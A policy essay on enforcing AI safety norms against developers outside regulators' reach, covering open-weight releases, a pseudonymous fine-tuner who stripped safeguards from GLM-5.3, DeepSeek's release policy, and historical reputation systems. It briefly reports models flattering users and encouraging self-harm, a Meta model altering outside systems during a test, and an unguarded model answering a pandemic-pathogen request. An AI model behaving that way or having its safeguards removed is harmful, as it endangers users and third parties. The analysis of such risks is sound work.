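# Enforcing safety norms among AI developers beyond the reach of any regulator

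## Which developers regulators cannot reach, and what else could restrain them

AI safety norms are shared expectations about what developers of artificial intelligence should test, withhold or refuse to build. Some countries have turned some of these expectations into law, but a law restrains only developers whom a regulator can find and penalize. Many are out of reach because they work in another country, publish models that anyone can copy, or use invented names. Other pressures may still restrain them. Merchants have long refused to deal with cheats, professional communities shun members who disgrace them, and banks, web hosts and chip makers turn customers away. Whether such pressures can restrain AI developers whom regulators cannot reach depends a good deal on who the developer is and whom the norm protects.

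In August 2026 Z.ai, a Beijing lab also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3, a language model it had trained to get better at finding security holes in software. At first only selected security partners had access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that after two weeks of evaluation with such partners, Z.ai published the model's 320 billion parameters under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and redistribute them. Someone calling themselves Audnai, whose country is not public, then produced a version without the safeguards and marketed it for "offensive cyber". Hugging Face, an American company that runs the best-known website for sharing models, distributed the file. The company took that version down in early October, but another altered GLM-5.3 from the same user was still up in November,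 according to Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026).

No regulator had authority over the whole chain. The Chinese government could give orders to Z.ai and the US government to Hugging Face, but it is not obvious that anyone could give orders to Audnai.

### What changes once weights are public

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own machines and give customers access through a website or an API (a connection through which other software can use the model). Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. Altering the weights by fine-tuning, which means further training on a small amount of data, takes a tiny fraction of the enormous computing power needed to produce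 them. Most uses of fine-tuning are innocent, but access to the weights also allows safeguard removal, which means altering a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. People share the results as "uncensored" or "abliterated" models, and Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face carried more than 6,500 of them in July 2026.

Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible, because the developer can stop offering the model but has no reliable way to stop people from using or sharing existing copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b,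 because it had published the weights and people were downloading them from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

Developers also lose other controls when they release a model's weights. Monitoring users, filtering their requests and banning abusers all require control over access to the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Training a model to refuse still has an effect after release, but whoever holds the weights can often undo it easily. Licence terms also still apply, but users may ignore them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point to allegations that Chinese military users worked with Meta's open-weight models although the licence prohibited it.

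AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. When a closed lab restricts a dangerous model, the benefit may therefore last only about half a year, at least for hacking. AISI cautions that the figures do not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

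### Three groups of developers

Known organisations that release weights are the easiest to find. Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek have offices, staff and bank accounts, and their home governments can set conditions before a release but cannot undo it afterwards. Governments do not always use this opportunity. Mark MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, observes that the American government's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered an outside company's systems during a test that a contractor had misconfigured. Meta plans to publish the weights of the model's successor, and MacCarthy thinks it would make no sense to exempt the successor from review for that reason.

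Labs outside a given regulator's territory are a separate problem, although the same lab can belong to both groups. Z.ai, for example, is a foreign lab to regulators in Washington and Brussels but a domestic one to those in Beijing. It has a name, customers and press releases, so foreign regulators know which company they would like to give orders to.

Anonymous fine-tuners don't reveal even a legal identity. Audnai, for example, is known only by a lasting pseudonym and the track record attached to it. Such developers seldom train a model from scratch, so they depend on an organisation that publishes a capable one, and usually on a host that distributes their version.

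### Reach is a matter of degree

A regulator's reach is its practical ability to identify a developer and to penalize or restrict the developer's people, assets or suppliers, and this ability is usually partial.

A Chinese model that Washington cannot block may still have needed Beijing's approval. The Chinese government "certainly has the ability" to stop labs from releasing weights, Graham Webster writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). He infers from the steady run of releases that officials have not yet regarded one as an unacceptable risk. But they have been tightening control. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. In October 2026 DeepSeek and another Chinese lab, MiniMax, completed a registration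 process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), which cites an account affiliated with state media. Beijing may not use this power to protect people in other countries. Webster expects it to act only when the risks it cannot mitigate outweigh the economic and reputational gains.

Washington's position is weaker, but it has some leverage. Cheung and Wang judge that, as of August 2026, it had no legal tool for controlling published weights. A January 2025 rule would have required licences for the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published ones, and the government withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect. Washington can more easily restrict what a Chinese lab buys than what it publishes. In November, The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow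 Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that new American limits on access to overseas data centres were one cause of delay to Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5.

The law can also reach an anonymous developer such as Audnai through Hugging Face, which can delete a file without knowing who uploaded it. Anonymity can also fail. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Tom Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of AI models. He edited his CV on the compromised server from which he was launching the attacks, and investigators learned from it his full name, his education and his home city, Addis Ababa.

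### Who else can enforce a norm

Five kinds of enforcer are available where a regulator's direct orders fail. Each needs specific knowledge and a specific kind of control.

| Enforcer | What it must know | What it must control |
|---|---|---|
| The developer itself | What its model can do once someone strips the safeguards | The decision to release |
| Trading partners, such as customers and investors | How the developer behaved in earlier dealings | Future business that the developer wants |
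| Peers, meaning other developers | Who broke the norm, and that others also regard it as a norm | Something the developer values, such as standing, collaboration or access to their models |
| Suppliers, such as hosts, payment processors, clouds and chip makers | What the customer is doing with the service | A service that is hard to replace |
| States acting on suppliers | Which suppliers the developer depends on | Legal power over those suppliers |

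Restraining a developer doesn't always require knowing its legal identity. Trading partners and peers can often rely on a lasting pseudonym, and a host can act on a file's label.

The clearest recent case of a developer restraining itself is the policy DeepSeek published on December 3, 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), permission to offer a model online no longer implies permission to publish its weights. Before releasing any weights, DeepSeek will test the model without its external filters in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A model weaker than the strongest open-weight rival in an area can be released under standard procedures. One that matches or beats that rival needs an analysis of critical dangers, mitigation measures, and approval from an ethics committee. For a model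 that reaches the level of the leading closed models, DeepSeek must also document a safety margin below its critical thresholds.

DeepSeek's policy is a meaningful restraint, but much weaker than a rule. The company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analysis for the most capable models. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, Liu (2026) writes that the committee's regular members come from inside the company, including its product and operations teams. Liu adds that it remains to be seen how such promises will hold up when safety and commercial interests conflict. The policy's lowest tier also depends on what competitors have already published, so a reckless release by another lab raises the level below which DeepSeek may publish under standard procedures. One company can freely publish a kind of model that another considers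 too dangerous to release, an underlying weakness that Özcan and colleagues had identified in 2025.

Trading partners have influenced Chinese labs before, though not in the direction a safety advocate would choose. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said in an interview that Cheung and Wang cite that the company had to be open to enter the American market, since "people just don't accept your API". Customers who distrusted a Chinese online service wanted to have the weights themselves, and this pressure led to more weights being published.

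Peers have a similar record. In July 2026, when American officials were considering a ban on Chinese models, 179 AI companies signed a letter against restrictions on open weights, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined them later, according to Just Security. This was the industry's largest joint action on open weights that summer. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called Anthropic the most prominent holdout, but Anthropic said it had never advocated a ban and described open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. When American labs did hinder Chinese ones, they were responding to a harm to themselves. The News International reports that OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences against distillation, the practice of training a model on a rival's outputs, and that this was also slowing Chinese releases.

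### Whom a norm protects

These examples have something in common. Customers and competitors punished, or rewarded, what affected them.

The norm against cheating buyers is partner-protecting, meaning that breaking it hurts the people the offender deals with. If someone sells an altered model and the file turns out to contain malware, the buyer knows what happened, has good reason to complain, and can take future business elsewhere without involving a court.

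"Do not help strangers to make a pathogen" is an outsider-protecting norm, because breaking it hurts third parties who have no dealings with the offender. MacCarthy reports that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and that the model answered. A user who asks such a question in earnest has no reason to stop using a model that answers it. The people who would fall ill have no business to withdraw, and they will probably never learn which fine-tuner removed the safeguards.

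Most AI safety norms protect outsiders in this way. Among buyers who want an unrestricted model, a fine-tuner can even earn a good reputation by breaking these norms thoroughly. Stokel-Walker found that Audnai advertises one altered version of GLM-5.3 as refusing just 7.5% of harmful requests. Pressure on behalf of outsiders therefore has to come from someone who is not a customer and has their own reason to care, such as a payment company worried about its brand or a host worried about the law.

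### Can anyone enforce a ban on published weights?

MacCarthy thinks hosting platforms and cloud providers control enough of the access to AI models for pressure on them to work. He wants the government to review capable models, open and closed alike, and ban those that fail, but he calls a ban on all open-weight models a terrible idea. To use a banned model, he argues, a bad actor would have to download the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run the model on servers belonging to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law reaches all of these companies. Outlawed models would survive underground, but few ordinary companies or users would want them, just as few want stolen credit cards. He sees the main gap in facilities, developers and customers outside American jurisdiction, and proposes to address it through cooperation with China, using access to the American market as a bargaining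 chip.

Others think enforcement becomes hopeless once a model's weights are published. The reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes and disagrees with, says published weights "are shared globally in minutes", so a ban would stop legitimate American users while bad actors abroad downloaded the files. Uren calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and would put the effort into better defences instead. The hacker he describes in Addis Ababa had used closed models, whose safeguards hardly got in the way. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Claude Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects a "dark economy" of providers who serve open-weight models to criminals, much like the existing trade in malware and stolen logins.

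MacCarthy overstates his premise. A copied file need not pass through an American company, and Saxe's dark providers would not rent from Amazon. MacCarthy also compares his ban with gun control, but a gun is gone once the police seize it, while a file that a host deletes may still be on ten thousand other disks. Peng's argument shows only that some copies will survive, not that everyone who wants to use one will be able to.

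One crux is how much hardware a model needs. Webster notes that the most capable open-weight models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, and an engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to deploy them at a threatening scale. As long as that holds, many would-be users must rent machines from providers that regulators may be able to reach. Uren imagines a world in which everybody has a top-tier model on a desktop computer, and he argues that a smaller, locally hosted model is already enough for routine hacking. Both views can be right because they concern different harms. A ban enforced through cloud providers could restrain what only the largest models can do, but do very little about the harms smaller models can cause.

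The other crux is how much an imperfect ban is worth, and Uren's own reporting on this is less bleak than his verdict. In the same newsletter he reviews Operation Endgame, a multinational police campaign against malware services. Several of the services came back quickly. Police disrupted Bumblebee in May 2024, and it had reappeared by October. SystemBC returned in less than three months. But the security firm Proofpoint found that criminals had to spend time and effort rebuilding their attack chains, and that the raids spread distrust among them. Uren compares the work to mowing a lawn, and repeated mowing does keep the grass shorter. The comparison makes a ban on weights look somewhat more effective than it would be, though, because a malware service needs servers that police can seize again, while a downloaded model needs only a disk.

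Eight cases offer evidence on how much of a banned activity stops, how much moves to another host or country, and what those who move lose by it. Three come from outside AI, where events have had longer to play out. Medieval merchants and diamond dealers punished cheats without courts, under norms that protected their partners. Anonymous drug markets and crime forums punished them without using legal names. Offshore radio stations, data havens and foreign-flagged ships deliberately put themselves outside a regulator's territory, and governments and companies went after their suppliers. The five AI cases each have a different main enforcer: fellow researchers, payment processors, a model host, outside testers who publicly grade foreign labs, and a state that controls the supply of chips. Several of these efforts failed, wholly or partly, and most of the evidence on where the activity went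 next comes from those failures.

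## Medieval merchants and diamond dealers: punishing cheats without courts

An eleventh-century merchant who shipped goods across the Mediterranean needed an agent at the other end to receive and sell them. The agent could run off with the cargo, report a lower price than the buyer had paid, or neglect the work, and a merchant hundreds of miles away had little chance of finding out. The Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who operated in the Muslim Mediterranean, faced this problem and often acted as one another's agents. The economist Avner Greif, in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993), argued that each agent's reputation in the group as a whole protected them, because an agent who cheated one Maghribi could expect to lose the business of the others.

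The evidence comes from the Cairo Geniza, a store of old papers in a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo. People left papers there because they might mention God, and much business correspondence went in with the religious texts. Greif (2012) reports in *The Maghribi traders* that the historian Moshe Gil published 818 documents connected with known traders. Most are letters between merchants and agents, 55 are accounts and 26 are court documents. In one letter, an agent explains that he acted as he did so that nobody could accuse him of exceeding his orders.

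Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader from Jerusalem, lost his good name when others accused him of embezzling money that belonged to a Maghribi elder. Greif reports that merchants as far away as Sicily then cancelled their dealings with him. Abūn complained to a former business associate that the man was ashamed to receive his letters, and wrote elsewhere that nobody in the region would join him in a venture. The historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, concludes that Abūn managed to clear his name but had little success keeping or extending his network.

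### When honesty pays

A little arithmetic shows how strong such a threat is. Suppose that being trusted earns an agent an extra r each year, compared with the best work he could get as a known cheat. He gives next year's income a weight of δ, between 0 and 1, and δ is low if he is impatient or plans to leave the trade soon. The extra income from next year onward is then worth δr + δ²r + δ³r and so on, which adds up to δr/(1−δ). Cheating brings a one-off gain of g, but with probability q the other merchants learn of it and stop hiring him. In this simplified version of Greif's reasoning, the agent stays honest if

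g ≤ q·δ·r/(1−δ)

Let r be 10 and δ be 0.9. If the others are certain to learn and act, q is 1 and the deterrent is 90. If the chance is only one in five, the deterrent is 18. An agent who could steal 50 would do so in the second case but not the first, and q must be at least about 0.56 to deter him. If he cares only half as much about next year as about this one, δ is 0.5 and the deterrent is 10, even when q is 1.

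The chance q depends on other merchants hearing about the cheating and then refusing to hire the cheat. Letters could spread the news, at least where a cheat could not come back under a new name. The refusal is harder to explain, since a merchant who has lost nothing might be happy to employ a skilled agent who stole from somebody else. Greif argues that someone whom nobody else will hire has little future income to lose, so a merchant would have to pay him more than an honest agent to keep him from stealing again. Each merchant therefore has a selfish reason not to hire him.

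The boycott works only while each merchant expects the others to refuse to hire a cheat. If others would hire him, he has as much to lose by cheating again as an honest agent does, so there is no reason to avoid him. It also helps if merchants can replace agents easily, because a merchant whose agent has served him well for years may keep him even after hearing that he robbed a stranger.

### Did the Maghribis need courts?

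The economic historians Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, reject most of this account. They accept that some of the traders belonged to a web of trusted associates that helped to enforce contracts informally. But they find that this web had no clearly defined membership and did not exclude others, and that no example in the documents proves a coalition like Greif's existed. In their view, the Maghribis used both the law and reputation to enforce agreements with agents, much as European merchants did.

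Part of the argument is about what happened to Abūn. Edwards and Ogilvie held that someone had accused him in a court of law of robbing the government, and that the reprimands came from traders 315 miles away but not from Sicily. Greif replies that the word in the letter is *majlis*, which can mean any gathering place, such as a courtyard or a synagogue. A court of law would have been a *beit din*. On his reading, Abūn only feared what would happen if the rumours reached the authorities, and the missing money came from the estate of a Maghribi trader from Sicily who had died in Jerusalem.

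Greif says he had always acknowledged that the Maghribis used courts, but he disputes that courts did much to keep overseas agents honest. He went through the secondary sources his critics cite and found only four disputes over agents in Jewish courts and none in a Muslim court. One of those cases appears 13 times in their footnotes. In *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, Greif also notes that in 2008 his critics called the legal system the main way the Maghribis enforced contracts, but by 2012 they thought the documents too thin for "sensible conclusions" about how much it mattered.

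That retreat helps Greif less than it might seem to. Finding only four lawsuits is fairly weak evidence that there were few, because people did not deposit their papers systematically and a synagogue's storeroom is an unlikely place to find the files of a Muslim court. The letters are better evidence for the other half of his claim, that traders worried about their reputation with people far beyond their current employer. The Geniza papers probably cannot settle whether that worry would have been enough to deter cheating without courts. Greif thinks courts supported reputation by making misconduct public and by helping to define what counted as misconduct. A court can therefore raise q in the condition above even if it never collects a debt.

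### A judge without police

Word of mouth becomes less reliable as a trading community grows. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) built a mathematical model of how a private judge could make up for that. They were thinking of the Champagne fairs, which drew merchants from much of Europe in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, and of the "law merchant", the commercial rules that judges chosen from among the merchants are supposed to have applied. Such a judge could rule against a merchant from a distant town but could not make him pay once he had left.

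In the model, two merchants who trade honestly earn 1 each. A merchant who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and the partner loses β. If both cheat, which amounts to not trading, both get nothing. Milgrom and colleagues show that honesty can last even if no two merchants ever meet twice, as long as everyone knows how their current partner behaved in the previous round and cares enough about future trade. A merchant who meets a known cheat cheats him in turn, and one who fails to do so becomes a target himself. But if merchants know only about their own past dealings and never meet the same partner again, everybody cheats every time.

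It would be very expensive to tell everyone everything, and the judge makes it unnecessary. Each round of trade goes as follows:

1. Before trading, a merchant can pay a fee, Q, to ask the judge whether the partner has any unpaid judgements.
2. The two merchants trade.
3. A merchant whose partner cheated can complain at a cost of C, but only if he paid for a query beforehand.
4. The judge, who is honest and makes no mistakes in the basic version, awards damages of J if the complaint is justified.
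5. The cheat pays or refuses. Nobody can force him, but the judge keeps a permanent record of any judgement he leaves unpaid.

Merchants refuse to trade honestly with anyone who has an unpaid judgement. A cheat who refuses to pay therefore loses all his future trades, each of which would have brought him 1 − Q after the fee. Paying costs him f(J), which can be more than J because assets may lose value when they change hands. He pays if

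f(J) ≤ δ(1−Q)/(1−δ)

This is the earlier condition with q equal to 1, the profit on a trade in place of the yearly premium r, and the saving from not paying in place of g. Here δ is the weight on the next trade instead of the next year. Damages also have a lower limit. They must cost the cheat at least α − 1, the extra profit from cheating, or he could cheat, pay them and still be better off. They must also cover C, or victims would not complain.

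Milgrom and colleagues show that these requirements can all be met under fairly harsh conditions. In one example, cheating pays seven times as much as an honest trade, the fee takes a third of an honest trader's profit, and a complaint costs three times that profit. Half the value of any assets handed over in settlement is lost. The system still holds if δ is at least 0.9. At that level, future trade is worth 0.9 × ⅔ ÷ 0.1, or 6, which equals the extra gain from cheating, 7 − 1.

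In the model, everyone also has a selfish reason to do things that mainly benefit others. A merchant who has lost his money has little reason to spend more on warning strangers, but he complains because he expects to collect damages, and his complaint also warns others. Merchants pay for the background check because those who skip it lose the right to complain, and their partners know this and cheat them. The fees for these checks support the judge even in years without disputes. The judge only has to tell a merchant whether a partner has unpaid judgements.

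The arrangement may fail if damages are too costly to pay, which can happen when traders live far apart and hold most of their wealth in land or family connections. It may also fail if a corrupt judge threatens to damage an honest merchant's reputation unless he pays a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues argue that the system can survive some of these threats because the judge has a business to protect, but they do not claim to have covered every form of extortion.

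### A whole town as guarantor

The judge needs a record for every individual merchant. Greif's 2006 book *Institutions and the Path to the Modern Economy* gives his fullest description of a system that could work without such records, which he calls community responsibility. If a merchant from one town failed to pay a creditor in another, the creditor's town could demand the money from the debtor's town. If the debtor's town refused, the creditor's court could seize goods from any of the debtor's fellow townsmen trading in the creditor's town.

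A lender therefore needed to know only where the borrower came from. The other merchants of that town had a strong interest in making him pay, and they were the people most likely to know who he was and where he lived. But innocent merchants could lose their goods. The system also relied on people being unable to lie about their home town, and Greif thinks it declined partly because such lies became easier as towns grew.

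It is doubtful that either system explains much about the Champagne fairs. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, conclude that public institutions enforced contracts there, not private judges or merchant communities. Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, notes that some research even questions whether the law merchant existed as a legal code. Milgrom and colleagues had said the fairs inspired their model and had allowed that a local lord might appoint the judges. If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, the model still proves that such a system could work, but the fairs are not an example of it working.

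### The Diamond Dealers Club

The New York diamond trade is the best example that someone could observe directly. For *Opting Out of the Legal System*, the law professor Bernstein (1992) studied the rules of the city's Diamond Dealers Club and talked to dealers about how they did business. The club had 2,000 members and usually a waiting list, and about 80 percent of the rough diamonds that entered the United States passed through a member's hands. A handshake and the words *mazel u'broche* made a deal binding. Buyers commonly took the stones at once and promised to pay in 30 or 60 days, which gave them plenty of opportunity to cheat.

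Members had to bring disputes with one another to the club's arbitrators and could not sue. The parties settled most of the roughly 150 complaints a year in compulsory conciliation. If the loser of a case paid promptly, the club officially kept the dispute and the outcome secret. If he had not paid within ten working days, the rules required the club to post his picture and the decision in its rooms and to inform the other diamond exchanges in a world federation of twenty. Most dealers also traded abroad, so one unpaid judgement could ruin a business almost at once.

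The diamond club's arbitration closely resembles the private judge in the model, including in what it makes public. Other dealers find out who has refused to pay, but they don't officially find out who broke an agreement. Bernstein sees good reasons for this secrecy. If the club published only the sums, a dealer who had made an honest mistake over an expensive stone would look worse than one who had stolen a cheap one. To avoid this, the club would have to publish the facts as well, and dealers would then demand the evidence rules and procedures that make courts slow. She also suggests that a dealer's willingness to accept a ruling may be what his future partners most need to know.

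Diamond dealers had practical reasons to avoid ordinary courts. A judgement in New York could take up to three years, and a dealer on a tight budget might have to stop trading long before that. Courts were also reluctant to compensate dealers for lost profits, which are hard to estimate in this trade. The arbitrators had to decide within ten days of a hearing and could award whatever damages they thought right. They also punished false accusations. When one dealer accused another of stealing a stone and then remembered where he had put it, the arbitrators ordered him to apologize publicly and give $50,000 to a Jewish charity.

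Bernstein describes the value of a dealer's reputation as the present value of the future deals he would lose by breaking a contract, minus whatever he could make up elsewhere. This is the right-hand side of the condition when q is 1, and it helps make sense of some of the trade's habits. Sellers usually put the largest stones up for public auction, partly because the gain from cheating on them could exceed the value of a reputation. The club also preferred suspending members to expelling them. An expelled dealer has no future business with the club left to lose, so that threat no longer deters him from suing it.

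The club dealt with visitors much as community responsibility dealt with strangers at medieval fairs. A dealer from out of town could enter the trading hall only if a member introduced him and accepted full financial responsibility for what he did there. In return, the member could collect one percent of the visitor's deals.

The club did have some support from courts, however. New York judges upheld the agreement to arbitrate, and a winner could ask them to confirm an award and make it legally enforceable. Winners rarely needed to, partly because a court case would have made the dispute public and damaged the loser's reputation. Rabbinical courts could also threaten Orthodox dealers with exclusion from the Jewish community. Reputation still seems to have been the main means of enforcement. In practice it was the only one when neither dealer belonged to a bourse, and Bernstein found that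 such dealers rarely sued each other either.

Jewish law and close social ties made the system much easier to build, but the trade was spreading to Asia and becoming more diverse. Bernstein thought the system could continue without those ties if information travelled well enough, and the federation was considering a rule that every bourse must have a fax machine. New centres also had reason to join because the De Beers cartel, which controlled 80 to 85 percent of the world's rough diamonds, backed the federation's efforts through its selling organization. Newcomers understood that a steady supply of stones depended on setting up a bourse and submitting to arbitration, so some of the discipline that looks like the effect of reputation was pressure from a dominant supplier.

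### What exclusion could not do

The club's one conspicuous failure came in the early 1980s, when it expelled Martin Rapaport. The official reason was that he had made the industry look bad by telling the press that its members would sell to the devil. According to Bernstein, the real reason was his weekly price list. Reliable price information helped retailers bargain and squeezed the profits of the manufacturers who supplied them. The club also brought an antitrust suit against him and asked a Jewish court to bar him from the community until he stopped publishing.

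None of these efforts worked. The suit led the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the club itself, though it later dropped the investigation. Rapaport challenged his expulsion in court, and the club eventually settled and took him back. By the time Bernstein wrote, Rapaport sat on the club's board of arbitrators, and dealers all over the world were using his list. The episode also made the club more dependent on the courts, because it would no longer expel a member until a court had confirmed the arbitrators' decision.

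Rapaport had not cheated anyone he traded with, so dealers had no commercial reason to avoid him, even if the club told every dealer in the world that he had broken its rules. Bernstein concludes that the industry's norms "only work when they capture information that the market values".

In a 1989 paper on whaling, which Bernstein quotes, the legal scholar Robert Ellickson proposed more generally that people in a close-knit group tend to develop "for the ordinary run of problems norms that are wealth maximizing". His best-known evidence, in his 1991 book *Order Without Law*, is from Shasta County, California. Ranchers' cattle there sometimes strayed onto other people's land, and the law on who had to pay for the damage differed from one part of the county to another. The neighbours took little notice of the law. They expected owners to take responsibility for their animals, kept a rough mental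 account of favours and damage, and punished repeat offenders mainly with gossip.

Ellickson's hypothesis is about the members' own wealth. The people whose fences the cattle broke belonged to the community, would meet the owner again, and could make his life unpleasant. The hypothesis gives no reason to expect a group to protect people who can't put that kind of pressure on it, and the group's norms may well make them worse off. Secrecy was one of the diamond trade's strongest norms. Bernstein observes that it helped keep out competitors and unwanted government regulation, which benefited the dealers but not obviously anyone else.

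Better information would not solve this problem. If every buyer learned that a dealer had seriously harmed someone outside the trade, they would still have no commercial reason to leave him, because he delivers the stones he promises. Hardly anyone would act on the offence, so q would stay close to zero. The same would happen with an AI developer whose customers want exactly what a safety norm forbids. The private judge in the model could not help either, because only a trading partner can bring a complaint.

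Groups sometimes punish people for reasons other than business. After the Second World War the Diamond Dealers Club refused to deal with Germans. Orthodox Jews had long dominated the trade, and its members had reason to want a boycott even without a broken contract. In 1951 an antitrust suit challenged the practice, and the club added an article to its bylaws warning members against any conduct that might look like restraint of trade.

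## Anonymous drug markets and crime forums: reputation without legal names

The Diamond Dealers Club could post a defaulter's picture on its wall because other dealers knew his face. People who trade drugs or stolen data online hide their identities from the police, and therefore from one another. A seller who has cheated too many buyers can open a new account the same day and look like an honest beginner.

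Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied how much cooperation can survive when people can replace their names this easily. One of their examples is a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse. That group banned her too, so she joined another, where she was claiming to be dying of AIDS at the time of the last report.

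### What a new name costs

In the merchant example, exclusion from the trade cost an agent 90 if the others were certain to hear of his cheating and act on it. Now suppose he can get a new name for 5. He would rather pay 5 than stay excluded, so 5 is all he stands to lose, and he will steal 50 if he gets the chance. Spreading the news faster would make no difference. If c is the cost of establishing a new name, the condition for honesty becomes

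g ≤ q·min(c, δr/(1−δ))

where "min" means the smaller of the two amounts.

The cost c includes any fee for the new name and the income a newcomer loses while nobody trusts him. If merchants withheld the extra 10 a year from every newcomer for eight years, a new name would cost about 51 in lost income and stealing 50 would no longer pay, but honest newcomers would also have to wait eight years for the extra income.

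Friedman and Resnick prove that some waste of this kind is unavoidable. In their model, strangers meet in random pairs. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a cheat who meets a cooperator earns 2 while the cooperator loses 1, and two cheats earn nothing. Everyone can look up each name's past behavior, but anyone can take a new name for free. After every round, a fraction α of the players leaves for good and newcomers replace them.

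If names were permanent, players could trust every newcomer and punish anyone who had just cheated. This fails when players can change their names, because a cheat can return as a newcomer. Established players can instead make newcomers "pay their dues" by cheating them some of the time, which the newcomers tolerate. Anyone who has been through this then has a reason to keep their name. Average earnings fall from 1 to 1 − α/(2−α), where α is the share of players who leave each round, or to about 0.95 if a tenth leave. No other arrangement does noticeably better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. Players could also threaten to stop cooperating after a single offence, but then one troll, or one person who hit the wrong key, would end cooperation for the whole community.

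The five percent loss is small partly because a cheater in the model gains only one extra round's profit. When cheating would gain more, newcomers' dues must be higher.

Friedman and Resnick also consider ways to avoid mistreating newcomers. An entry fee works if everyone is about equally rich. Otherwise, a fee high enough to deter a wealthy cheat also keeps out honest people who can't afford it. A bond, which a member loses only by misbehaving, is fairer, but somebody has to hold the money and judge disputes.

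Their own proposal is a pseudonym that each person can get only once in each community. They compare the cryptography to an envelope in which an applicant seals a chosen name with a sheet of carbon paper. The issuer checks the applicant's real identity and signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the name, which the issuer never sees. Someone who was banned could not return under a second certified name. The issuer would still know who had applied. Pseudonymous makers of altered AI models might accept that, since their hobby is mostly legal, but drug dealers would not want to be on such a list.

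### What a good rating is worth

Silk Road, the first large online drug market, operated from February 2011 to October 2013. Buyers rated sellers after each purchase, much as they do on eBay. In *Order without Law*, Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten (2017) analysed a dataset of Silk Road transactions and found that sellers with a better rating history charged higher prices and sold faster than sellers with a bad history or none.

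Unlike the Maghribi traders, Silk Road's buyers had no courts to turn to. *Reputation influences collaboration within cryptomarket for drugs* (Ruiter, 2019) questions whether a market needs such institutions for order to develop. Silk Road did have an administrator, however, who called himself Dread Pirate Roberts and tried to protect buyers and sellers from each other. He also tried to build a shared culture of good conduct, but Zajacz (2022) judges that these norms were too weak to control what anonymity made possible. Ratings, unlike appeals to shared values, gave sellers a financial reason to behave well.

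A link between ratings and prices does not prove that higher ratings cause higher prices, since a seller with better drugs may earn both. A better test became possible in March 2015, when the market Evolution suddenly disappeared. Evolution and Agora had together handled more than 90 percent of the business, and many Evolution sellers moved to Agora, where they had to open new accounts without their old ratings. In *Dealing with Uncertainty*, Eschenbaum and Liebert (2021) tracked these sellers by the public encryption keys they used on both sites, which let them observe the same sellers with and without a reputation.

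The sellers' prices fell gradually, by up to 9 percent on average after seven to nine weeks. They recovered after twelve or thirteen weeks, which is about how long a new seller needs to earn a high rating. Eschenbaum and Liebert put the average revenue loss at $4,800. Other studies, and their own simpler regressions, show smaller effects or none. Taylor (2026) finds that higher ratings are associated with higher prices for nearly all products, but written reviews are associated with higher prices for fewer products.

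The $4,800 is a rough estimate of c. A seller who had collected $20,000 for drugs he had not yet sent could apparently gain by keeping the money and starting again. The true cost to a cheat is probably somewhat higher. The sellers from Evolution kept their encryption keys, so their old customers could recognise them, but a cheat would have to give up both the key and the customers. Eschenbaum and Liebert still doubt that excluding a seller from these markets can be an effective punishment, since the seller can always return under a new pseudonym.

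### Escrow, deposits and arbitration

Markets can also reduce g, the gain from cheating. With escrow, the buyer pays the market, which passes the money to the seller once the buyer confirms that the goods have arrived. A seller who doesn't send the goods isn't paid, so it matters less whether he can change his name.

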